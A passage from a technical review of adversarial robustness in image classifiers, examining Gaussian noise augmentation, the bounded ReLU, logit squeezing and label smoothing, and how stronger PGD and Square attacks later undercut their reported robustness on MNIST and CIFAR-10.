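| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 18.23% |

MMA was about as robust as adversarial training at the usual budget and more robust at twice that budget, but TRADES was clearly more robust than MMA at 8/255. On the first 100 test images, an attack that doesn't use gradients found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, which is some evidence against obfuscated gradients. Ding and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, and a stronger attack could lower the figures. MMA also lacks the gain in clean accuracy that made Deep Defense attractive. Yan and colleagues point out that the MMA networks reached at most 89.4% on unaltered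 CIFAR-10 images, while an ordinary network reached about 95.8%.

When Ding and colleagues trained with the margin objective alone, the loss also became very flat around the images, which made it harder to find the nearest boundary with PGD. This spoiled the training, which depends on an accurate $\delta^*$. They fixed the problem by adding the ordinary loss on unaltered images, which made the loss steeper again. Deep Defense also keeps the ordinary loss on every image, which gives it some protection against the same failure.

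## What does training on Gaussian noise do to a classifier?

Margin methods such as Deep Defense and MMA have to run an attack at every training step to find out where the boundary is. Gaussian augmentation needs no attack. The training program adds normally distributed random numbers to the pixel values of an image, keeps the label, and trains on the result. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this as a defence and combined it with a small change to the network's activation function. Their objective replaces the worst case of adversarial training with an average:

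$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\big].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. Nobody can compute the inner average exactly for a deep network, so Zantedeschi and colleagues draw ten noisy copies of each training image and average the loss over them. With pixel values between 0 and 1, they set $\sigma$ to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 noise typically shifts a value by about 13 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

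They give two reasons to expect robustness. First, adversarial training protects an image mainly in the direction that the attack found, while random noise covers many directions. Second, because Gaussian noise produces small changes more often than large ones, the network's confidence should fall gradually as an input moves away from the training images.

The second reason rests on experiments with two two-dimensional toy data sets, where noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ made the network's confidence change more smoothly than other kinds of augmentation. Noise that large presumably mixes copies of the two classes. Images are much further apart. Two CIFAR-10 pictures that differ by 0.1 in every value are 5.5 apart in $L_2$ distance, and noise at $\sigma = 0.05$ will almost never move a copy of one closer to the other. Every noisy copy also keeps its original label with full certainty, so where copies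 of different classes never mix, lower confidence does not reduce the training loss.

The computational saving also depends on how the noise is drawn. Random numbers take almost no time to generate, but using ten noisy copies of each image means processing ten times as many images in each pass through the data. That takes about as much computation as adversarial training with ten PGD steps, unless the network then needs fewer passes. Drawing one new noisy copy each time an image is used avoids the extra work. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained their networks this way in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

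### The bounded ReLU

The usual ReLU activation has no upper limit, so a small change in the pixels can grow as it passes from layer to layer. Zantedeschi and colleagues cap it at a ceiling $t$, which they set to 1:

$$f_t(x) = \min\big(\max(x, 0),\, t\big).$$

They support this by comparing two bounds. In an ordinary network, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by at most $M\|\delta\|$, where $M$ is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference. With the bounded ReLU, the change is at most $t\|\mathbf{1}\|$ whatever the weights are, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones.

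The second bound is nearly trivial, because any two output vectors with entries between 0 and $t$ satisfy it. With ten outputs and $t = 1$, it limits the distance between them to about 3.2, but the softmax probabilities of any network can differ by at most about 1.4. The bound also doesn't shrink as $\delta$ does, so it doesn't rule out a tiny perturbation changing the label.

In their tests, the effect of the cap depended on the network. Under the fast gradient sign method on MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.1, the cap raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.88% to 87.74%. It lowered the accuracy of a network with a residual connection (a shortcut that skips some layers) from 61.88% to 58.51%. There is no clear sign that the cap made the attack on the plain network less effective, though it could have, because a unit at its ceiling has zero gradient. Examples made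 for the capped network fooled it more often than examples made for the uncapped one, as is normally the case.

### What the noise adds to the loss

For small noise, one can work out what averaging does to the loss by expanding it to second order:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla \ell(x)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H(x)\,\delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The first-order term averages to zero because $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. Products of the noise at two different pixels also average to zero, and each squared term averages to $\sigma^2$. This leaves

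$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,H(x),$$

where the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. So to this order training on noise penalises the curvature of the loss, and the gradient, which is what most attackers follow, drops out. The two are still connected, since a network whose logits change steeply usually has a sharply curved loss as well.

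Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived this connection for noise added to prevent overfitting. For a squared-error loss, the extra term has two parts. One contains the squared slopes of the network's outputs, and the other multiplies second derivatives by the remaining error. The second part has no lower bound, so minimising the whole expression directly is unsafe. But at the minimum, the output is almost equal to the average target for that input, and the second part vanishes to order $\sigma^2$. This leaves the penalty on squared slopes, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, which is a classical method for favouring smooth functions. Bishop found a similar simplification for cross-entropy. His derivation assumes plentiful data, a network flexible enough to reach that minimum, and small noise, but $\sigma = 0.3$ is not small on a scale from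 0 to 1.

Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the analysis to noise added at every layer. The part that comes from noise on the input is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J^\top H_Z\, J\big),$$

where $J$ contains the slopes of the logits with respect to the pixels and $H_Z$ the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy, $H_Z$ depends only on the predicted probabilities, and the expression is never negative. In their experiments, the full version of this term outweighed the higher-order remainder at the start of training. Networks trained with the formula also had nearly the same test loss throughout as networks trained with real noise. Camuto and colleagues conclude that the noise favours functions without rapid oscillations and produces larger classification margins.

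A linear classifier with two classes shows where the penalty acts. If the logit is $w \cdot x + b$ and the classifier gives the correct class probability $p$, the penalty is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\|w\|_2^2 .$$

With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\|w\|_2 = 10$, the penalty is 0.031 for an image at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0012 for one at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller. Like the exponential in Deep Defense, the noise mainly affects images near the boundary.

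### Formulas in place of samples

If a formula captures most of the effect of the noise, the program could minimise the formula instead of sampling noise. Bishop proposed this, and also proposed training without noise and then correcting the weights in a single calculation. For small noise, both methods are equivalent to training on noisy samples.

For larger noise or steeper networks, the loss with the penalty added can differ greatly from the true average loss under noise. Suppose an image lies 0.1 from the boundary of the linear classifier, and training multiplies all its weights until $\|w\|_2 = 100$. The boundary hasn't moved, but $p$ is now so close to 1 that the loss with the penalty added is only 0.0006. The true average loss is about 0.06, a hundred times higher, because 2.3% of noisy copies cross the boundary and the steep classifier misclassifies some of them with high confidence.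 Training on the formula would miss these mistakes, which training on noisy samples would detect.

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, use a different shortcut. They compute the network's average output under noise and apply the loss to that average. If the first layer is linear and a ReLU follows, each hidden unit receives a normally distributed input with known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Its average value after the ReLU is then exactly

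$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/s) + s\,\varphi(\mu/s),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ its density. The program passes these averages through the remaining layers, treating the layers as linear in that neighbourhood, which costs little more than one extra pass through the network.

Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the loss of the average logits is never larger than the average loss. This objective is therefore a lower bound on the one it replaces, and it can be low even when the network misclassifies many noisy copies. If half of the copies have a logit of 6 in favour of the correct class and half have $-2$, the network gets half of them wrong. The average loss is 1.06, but the loss at the average logit of 2 is only 0.13.

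Alfadly and colleagues report that their method improves robustness to noise as much as adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of each image to the training set. They measured how often random noise left the predicted label unchanged, over noise levels from 0 to 0.5. An unchanged label counts even if it is wrong, so they compared only networks with similar clean accuracy. They did not attack any of the networks, so their results do not show whether the method helps against adversarial examples.

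### How well do ten copies estimate the average?

Zantedeschi and colleagues do sample, and they give a bound on the resulting error. If $\bar\ell_N$ is the average loss over $N$ noisy copies of an image and $\mu_\ell$ the true average, they write

$$\Pr\big[\,|\bar\ell_N - \mu_\ell| \ge t\,\big] \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2 N}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

They derive this bound from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires quantities with fixed limits, but cross-entropy has no upper limit. A bound of this form does hold for Gaussian noise if moving the image by a distance $r$ never changes the loss by more than $r$, but the paper does not state this condition. A bound on errors in both directions also needs a factor of 2 in front.

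Even if the condition holds, the bound is weak on MNIST. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $N = 10$ and $t = 0.1$, it gives $e^{-0.56} \approx 0.57$, so the estimate could be off by 0.1 or more over half the time. The corrected bound is 1.15, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% would take 67 copies. For the smaller noise on CIFAR-10, the printed formula gives two in a billion, but that relies entirely on the unstated condition. If the loss can change ten times as fast as the input, the figure becomes 0.82.

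The bound also applies only to weights fixed before the noise is drawn, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit those ten copies. Using more copies, or fresh ones in every pass, would help, but it would not remove a more basic limitation: the average loss around an image can be low even when an adversarial example lies very close to it.

### Why random noise rarely finds the nearest boundary

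Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance $d$. Noise on a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, but only its movement at right angles to the boundary matters. That movement is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The noise therefore crosses the boundary with probability

$$\Pr[\text{error}] = \Phi(-d/\sigma), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\Pr[\text{error}]).$$

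At $\sigma = 0.05$, the error rate and the distance correspond as follows.

| Errors among noisy copies | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.064 |
| 1% | 0.116 |
| 0.1% | 0.155 |
| 1 in a million | 0.238 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.300 |

The noise has a typical length of $0.05\sqrt{3072} \approx 2.8$, far longer than any of these distances. A network can therefore classify 99% of noisy copies correctly at a distance of 2.8 and still have an adversarial example at 0.116, about 24 times closer.

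Training on Gaussian noise is therefore a weak way to improve worst-case robustness. Ten copies of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images make 500,000 noisy images. Once the boundary is about 0.23 away from every original, only about one of these copies is expected to be misclassified. Extra confidence still lowers the loss a little, but there are almost no mistakes left to correct. At a distance of 0.5, about one draw in $10^{23}$ would be misclassified. An attack such as PGD can still find a mistake at that distance because it searches for the harmful direction.

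For a given error rate, stronger noise corresponds to a greater distance from the decision boundary. At $\sigma = 0.3$, a 1% error rate corresponds to a distance of 0.70. Too much noise makes an image unrecognisable, which limits how strong the noise can be. Handwritten digits stay recognisable under much more noise than small colour photographs do.

One could also change the shape of the noise. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats Gaussian augmentation as the special case in which the distribution of perturbations stays fixed, and obtains larger gains by optimising that distribution during training. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) uses Gaussian augmentation as a baseline for noise injected inside the network, with correlations copied from its units' responses to altered images. Correlations copied from responses to Gaussian noise gave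 about as much adversarial robustness as those from responses to adversarial examples, but slightly less against small white-box attacks.

### Does the flat-boundary picture fit real networks?

The boundaries of real networks curve, so the formula might not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat enough, the distance an image has to move in a random direction before its label changes is roughly $\sqrt{n}$ times the minimal perturbation, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived the same scaling for linear classifiers under uniform and Gaussian noise and found that the predictions held for deep image classifiers.

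Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who searches for the best perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of $m$ dimensions. The smallest successful perturbation is then about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the smallest one in the full $n$-dimensional space. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be too small to notice.

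Fawzi and colleagues tested this prediction on four networks, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. This agreement is close, but it does not extend all the way to pure noise. The proof requires flatter boundaries for smaller subspaces, and the flattest for a single random direction. They could check the flatness only roughly, on two-dimensional slices, where the boundaries were flat enough for subspaces with a thousandth of the dimensions. They also found both distances with a method similar to DeepFool, so the ratio may be more accurate than the distances.

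Ford and colleagues tested the link with Gaussian noise. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, that error would be at a distance of 2.33 times the noise level. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance was close to this prediction, whether the network had ordinary, Gaussian or adversarial training. Adversarial examples are therefore about as close as the networks' error rates in noise would suggest, and a strangely shaped boundary isn't needed to explain them.

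Gaussian and adversarial training both raised the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but Gaussian training raised the noise level more and adversarial training raised the distance more. The adversarially trained network also deviated most from the flat-boundary prediction, with its nearest error farther away than predicted. In separate tests with 100 steps of PGD, Gaussian augmentation improved adversarial robustness moderately, and adversarial training improved it more.

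The paper also gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image wrong, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. At $\sigma = 0.05$ and 1% error, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.116 of an error. The bound applies only to the noisy copies, and the original image's nearest error could be further away. Ford and colleagues found that real networks were already close to this bound, so the only way to move errors much further from noisy images is to make fewer mistakes in noise.

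Classifying noisy images accurately turns out to be hard. Ford and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network for each of several noise levels and tested each one on new images with the same level of noise.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% |
| 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |

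The networks learned to handle noise on the training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones. Another test used noise at $\sigma = 0.1$ in both training and testing, and about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. If the boundary is flat, those images lie within 0.31 of a misclassified point.

A shortage of training images may be part of the reason. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) approximates training on unlimited data using an artificial visual task. Ordinary training still left adversarial examples almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise reduced adversarial errors by around 90%, and those that remained tended to be near the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult. Natural photographs are limited in number and have no known true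 boundary, so the result shows what noise training can do under ideal conditions.

The choice of noise level also involves a trade-off between performance on noisy and clean images. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) found that adding noise to as little as 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images substantially reduced the test loss on noisy images, but noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ increased the loss on clean ones, especially when much of the training set was noisy. Training on noise can also reduce accuracy on images corrupted in other ways. Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 85.7% accurate on images with severely reduced contrast, compared with 19.4% for a network trained on noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$.

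MNIST is an exception to the link between accuracy under Gaussian noise and distance to the nearest adversarial example. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that was robust to small $L_\infty$ perturbations. It was only 78.2% accurate under noise at $\sigma = 0.3$, while an ordinary network reached 96.9%. Because the digits are nearly black and white, a network can become robust to small changes by learning to round each pixel to black or white, and the assumption of a flat decision boundary then fails. MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to how noise training affects classifiers on other datasets.

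### The original results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main white-box evidence in Zantedeschi and colleagues' paper comes from MNIST. They increased a fast-gradient-sign perturbation in small steps until the network's prediction changed, then recorded the length of the perturbation relative to the image. The average relative length rose from 0.202 for the undefended network to 0.440 with Gaussian augmentation, and to 0.471 when the bounded ReLU was added. It was only 0.226 with adversarial training on one-step examples, and 0.308 with virtual adversarial training, which uses the perturbations that most change the network's predictions. The paper includes no network trained on PGD examples.

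These distances reflect the fast gradient sign method more than the decision boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already found that the method needs much larger perturbations than DeepFool. The undefended network kept 52% accuracy under this attack and the noise-trained one 74%, although an attack that enlarges the perturbation until the answer changes should leave almost no image correctly classified. Either the attack failed on many images, or the accuracies measure something else. If it failed, the average distances depend on how Zantedeschi and colleagues counted the failures, which they don't explain.

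They also measured the average slope of the loss at the test images. Gaussian augmentation reduced it from 0.061 in the undefended network to 0.024, as the theory predicts. Adding the bounded ReLU raised it to 0.075, even though this combination had the largest distance. Smoothness at the test images therefore can't explain the extra distance that the bounded ReLU seemed to provide.

The other tests were black-box. Zantedeschi and colleagues made adversarial examples for an undefended residual network and tested each defended network on them. Besides the attacks already described, they used a version of the fast gradient sign method that starts with a random step, and JSMA (the Jacobian saliency map attack), which changes the most influential pixels one after another. The table gives the accuracy on the transferred examples.

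| Network | Fast gradient sign | Random step first | DeepFool | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undefended | 94.46% | 40.70% | 92.95% | 97.95% | 93.10% |
| MNIST, Gaussian | 98.47% | 80.25% | 97.84% | 98.96% | 97.87% |
| MNIST, Gaussian and bounded ReLU | 98.08% | 75.50% | 98.00% | 98.88% | 98.03% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 51.55% | 57.22% | 77.76% | 76.85% | 77.79% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 59.96% | 71.93% | 76.80% | 76.45% | 76.61% |
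| CIFAR-10, Gaussian and bounded ReLU | 55.65% | 69.43% | 74.97% | 74.73% | 74.78% |

On MNIST, Gaussian augmentation helped against every attack. On CIFAR-10, it helped against the two fast-gradient attacks, but did slightly worse than the undefended network against DeepFool, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. No defence in the paper matched the undefended network against these three attacks. Zantedeschi and colleagues write that their methods consistently made the CIFAR-10 model more robust than the other defences did. This is true of Gaussian augmentation alone, but with the bounded ReLU added, it did slightly worse against the same three attacks than label smoothing, which trains on softened labels. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner make perturbations barely large enough to fool the network they were designed for, so few transfer to other networks. The small losses on CIFAR-10 may simply reflect lower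 accuracy on clean images.

The largest gains on both data sets came against the attack that begins with a random step. That step adds Gaussian noise, which the defended networks had seen throughout training, so this test favoured them most. Zantedeschi and colleagues used only fast-gradient attacks in their white-box tests, and did not run DeepFool, JSMA or Carlini-Wagner directly against the noise-trained networks. Carlini and Wagner soon afterwards attacked the defence with full knowledge of it.

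## What happened when Gaussian-trained networks were attacked?

A few months after the original tests of Gaussian augmentation, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tried their own $L_2$ attack on it. They couldn't obtain the original code, so they rebuilt the defence from its description, with the same noise levels (0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10) and the same bounded ReLU. They did not adapt the attack to the defence. For each of the first 1,000 test images, they chose a wrong class at random and searched for the nearest image that the network would put in that class, and the search succeeded every time.

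| Network | Mean $L_2$ distance, MNIST | Increase | Mean $L_2$ distance, CIFAR-10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 5% | 0.58 | 4% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.66 | 30% | 0.66 | 18% |
| Gaussian noise and bounded ReLU | 2.58 | 26% | 0.67 | 20% |

The 100% success rate is weak evidence against the defence, because this attack can change the input by any amount and ought to succeed against any network. The distance between the original and adversarial inputs matters more, and it grew only modestly. Carlini and Wagner write that the full defence increased this distance by 30% on MNIST, but their table gives 26% for the full defence and 30% for Gaussian noise alone. Adding the bounded ReLU to Gaussian noise brought no clear benefit.

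On CIFAR-10, the gain is smaller than the differences between undefended networks. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments on two other defences in the same paper, the undefended CIFAR-10 networks had mean distances of 0.30 and 0.43, compared with 0.56 here. They also say that adversarial training increases the distance much more than noise does, though they didn't measure this themselves.

### Why the one-step attack showed a doubling

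Zantedeschi and colleagues had reported that Gaussian noise raised the average distance on MNIST from 0.202 to 0.440. But they measured distance differently, so the two sets of figures can't be compared without conversion.

Their distances are relative to the length of the image. An MNIST digit has an average length of about 9.2, so the two figures correspond to absolute distances of roughly 1.9 and 4.0. Dividing by length barely affects the comparison between networks, since an image has the same length whichever network is attacked.

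The attacks also had different goals. Zantedeschi and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, while Carlini and Wagner required a particular wrong class, which usually takes a larger perturbation and can never take a smaller one. Carlini and Wagner still reached the chosen class at an average distance of 2.66 on the noise-trained network, while the one-step attack needed about 4.0 to reach any wrong class. So most of the apparent doubling probably came from the one-step attack performing badly on noise-trained networks.

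This comparison assumes that the rebuilt network resembles the original. Carlini and Wagner also did not report an untargeted attack, so we don't know how much the distance to the *nearest* wrong class changed. That distance could have grown by more than 30%.

### Do the attacks become visible?

Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed only that an attacker would need to make changes large enough for a person to see. As evidence, they showed perturbed versions of ten MNIST digits and measured how far adversarial examples were from the nearest training image. That distance averaged 3.90 for the undefended network and 10.36 for the one trained on Gaussian noise. But they made those examples with the one-step attack, whose perturbations were much larger than needed to fool the network.

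The distances from the stronger attack give little support to the claim. A perturbation of length 0.67, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 3 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 2.6 for the undefended network. People are unlikely to notice the difference. On MNIST, the average change rises from about 19 for the undefended network to 23, and both may well be visible against a black background. Carlini and Wagner also conclude that the defence doesn't make adversarial examples easier to see.

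The training noise has a typical length of 8.4 on MNIST and 2.8 on CIFAR-10, which is three to four times the distances in the table. This fits the explanation of random noise in the previous section.

The same account may explain why CIFAR-10 gained less than MNIST. The undefended CIFAR-10 network's average distance of 0.56 was already 11 times the noise level, compared with about 7 times on MNIST. Even if the nearest class were half as far away, the CIFAR-10 network would misclassify almost no noisy copies.

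### Accuracy at a fixed budget

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, attacked MNIST networks trained with Gaussian noise as the only defence, using 40-step PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3. Networks trained with the original noise level of 0.3 kept about 3% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss, and about 1% when it used the difference between logits. Raising the noise level to 0.7 increased accuracy against the cross-entropy attack to 14%.

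The same networks classified adversarial examples made for an undefended network with about 81% accuracy at a noise level of 0.3 and 89% at 0.7. Transfer tests, which made up most of the original evidence for Gaussian augmentation, are therefore a very poor guide to its white-box robustness.

### Combining noise with small logits

Other researchers tried to make the noise more effective by adding a penalty on the network's logits. The idea came from a control experiment in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018). The paper's main method, adversarial logit pairing, trains a network to give similar logits to an image and an adversarial version of it. As a control, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow tried *clean logit pairing*, which does the same for two randomly chosen training images, usually from different classes. Robustness rose sharply, although there is no obvious reason for this to help. They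 suspected that the penalty worked by keeping the logits small, so they also tried penalising the size of the logits directly, which they called *logit squeezing*.

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing both worked best with Gaussian noise added during training. Unlike adversarial training, neither requires attacking the network as it trains. On MNIST, logit squeezing with noise reached 86.4% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack with one random start and a budget of 0.3. Adversarial training reached 93.2%, and noise alone about 25%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, clean logit pairing reached 39.1% against a ten-step attack with a budget of 12/255, compared with 44.4% for adversarial training.

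Small logits don't by themselves make a network robust. Dividing every logit by ten changes none of the network's answers or decision boundaries. Shafahi and colleagues estimate an image's $L_\infty$ distance to another class as a single step of DeepFool does, by dividing the gap between the two classes' logits by the size of the difference between those logits' gradients. Dividing the logits by ten shrinks both quantities tenfold, so the estimate stays the same. A penalty on the logits can increase the estimate only if it shrinks the gradient difference by a larger factor than the logit gap. Shafahi and colleagues found that adversarial training does this, and they hoped to reproduce the effect without adversarial examples.

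Besides logit squeezing, they used label smoothing, which moves a share $\alpha$ of the target probability from the correct class to all classes equally. They set $\alpha$ as high as 0.95. At that value, with ten classes, the network learns to give the correct class a probability of 14.5% and every other class 9.5%, which requires a logit gap of only 0.42. On MNIST, a network trained with label smoothing but no noise had 0% accuracy under the 40-step attack. With noise and much longer training, accuracy was 83.6%.

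Their CIFAR-10 results looked even better. Against a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, a network with logit squeezing and noise kept 49.7% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for an adversarially trained one. It was also more accurate on clean images (90.5% against 87.3%).

### What longer attacks found

Adversarial logit pairing was the first of these methods to fail a re-test. Kannan and colleagues had reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, using attacks of at most ten steps that had to reach a particular wrong class. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps and reduced accuracy to 0.6%. The attack produced the chosen class 98.6% of the time. They attacked the networks that Kannan and colleagues had released, but Kannan and colleagues told them that the published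 figures came from different, unreleased ones. This defence doesn't depend on Gaussian noise, so its failure is weak evidence about noise training.

The noise-based versions failed too. Kannan and colleagues hadn't released those networks, so Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own with Gaussian noise for *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They attacked 1,000 test images from each data set, first with standard PGD settings and then with more and larger steps. Finally, they repeated the longer attack from many random starting points and counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed.

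*Square Attack* (2019) later tested the same networks with an attack that doesn't rely on gradients. The attack makes random changes to square patches of an image and keeps those that bring the image closer to a wrong answer. The paper reports a single run, with at most 20,000 queries per image. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

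| Network | Standard PGD, one start | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |
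| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% | – |

On MNIST, the standard attack used 40 steps of 0.01, and the longer one used 200 steps of about 0.2 from up to 10,000 starting points. On CIFAR-10, the standard attack used 10 steps of 2/255, and the longer one used 400 steps of 4/255 from up to 100 starting points. Logit squeezing appeared more robust than adversarial training under the standard attack on CIFAR-10, but less robust under the longer attack.

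The attack needed so many attempts because the loss around an image had many local peaks where PGD could get stuck. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, 100 attempts would find one about 10% of the time, and 10,000 would almost certainly find one. The adversarially trained MNIST network lost less than five points to the same 10,000 attempts, so repetition alone does not defeat every network.

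Square Attack, which uses no gradients, supports this explanation. A single run did about as well on MNIST as thousands of gradient-based attempts, which suggests that the gradients were pointing PGD in unhelpful directions. Mosbach and colleagues found the same collapse on Tiny ImageNet, where accuracy against targeted attacks fell from 12–13% to below 1% for both methods.

Their networks were not exact copies of the originals. With the same attack settings on MNIST, their squeezed network started at 70.6%, compared with the 86.4% that Kannan and colleagues had reported. The original could have been somewhat more robust, but a high score against a 40-step attack from one starting point isn't good evidence that it was.

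### How far can the later CIFAR-10 results be trusted?

Shafahi and colleagues knew about this problem and ran some stronger attacks. Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 reduced the accuracy of their squeezed CIFAR-10 network from 49.7% to 40.9%. They acknowledge that it was less robust than the adversarially trained network under the longer attack. In a separate 20-step test, using up to nine random starting points lowered accuracy by only about two points. Mosbach and colleagues, however, had combined many starting points with hundreds of larger steps.

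They also found that accuracy reached zero when the attacker could change the pixels without limit, and took this as a sign that the gradients were working. But accuracy fell slowly. At a budget of 50/255, the network still had 14.5% accuracy after 30 steps, while the adversarially trained network that Ding and colleagues tested was down to 12.3% at 16/255. A network that is less robust than an adversarially trained one at a small budget is unlikely to be more robust at a budget several times larger, so PGD was probably still missing adversarial examples.

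Some of their other networks showed clearer warning signs. One label-smoothed network had 46.8% accuracy when PGD used the cross-entropy loss, but only 19.3% when it used the difference between logits. Another had 34% accuracy under 20 PGD steps but 2% under a single step, although an iterated attack should be stronger. It also had only 10% accuracy on examples transferred from a different network. Random guessing would give the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, so that result could also come from a mistake in running the test.

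*Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how misleading PGD can be for this kind of network. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with heavy label smoothing ($\alpha = 0.9$) and no noise, then attacked it at a budget of 8/255. It kept 74.8% accuracy under 20 PGD steps, compared with 51.2% for an adversarially trained network. Oddly, its accuracy was lower, at 64.0%, under ten larger steps. An attack that switched to a different wrong class on each of its 18 attempts reduced accuracy to 25.0%. Another, which chose 20 starting points with very different logits, reduced it to 0.15%, while the adversarially trained network kept 49.1%.

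These networks were trained without noise, so Fu and colleagues' result doesn't directly refute the one by Shafahi and colleagues. But it shows that a label-smoothed network can look much more robust than an adversarially trained one under 20-step PGD, yet have almost no robustness. The 40.9% for logit squeezing with noise is best read as a loose upper bound.

### What noise training is still good for

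Gaussian augmentation seems to move the decision boundary a little further away. The $L_2$ gains of 18% to 30% come from a strong attack that succeeded on every image, so they are more credible than the doubling under the one-step attack. But the gain of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the $L_2$ norm of up to 1.74 that the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows.

The benefit is larger when the images themselves are noisy, such as photos a camera sensor captures poorly in low light, because the network was trained on images with random noise.

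Training with Gaussian noise may not improve accuracy under other kinds of corruption, and in tests by Ford and colleagues, accuracy fell sharply on low-contrast images. One plausible reason is that a network can learn to cope with noise by ignoring faint differences between pixels, and low-contrast images consist mostly of such differences. A classifier trained with noise to handle poor-quality images therefore needs testing on each kind of corruption likely to occur in use.

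## What can be guaranteed when Gaussian noise is also added at test time?

Attacks can only give upper bounds on robustness, and for networks trained on Gaussian noise those bounds kept falling as attacks improved. Adding noise at test time as well makes it possible to prove a lower bound. In this method, called randomised smoothing, the classifier labels many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. The share of copies given that label is used to compute a *certified radius*, a distance within which no attack can change the answer.

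### A first guarantee from differential privacy

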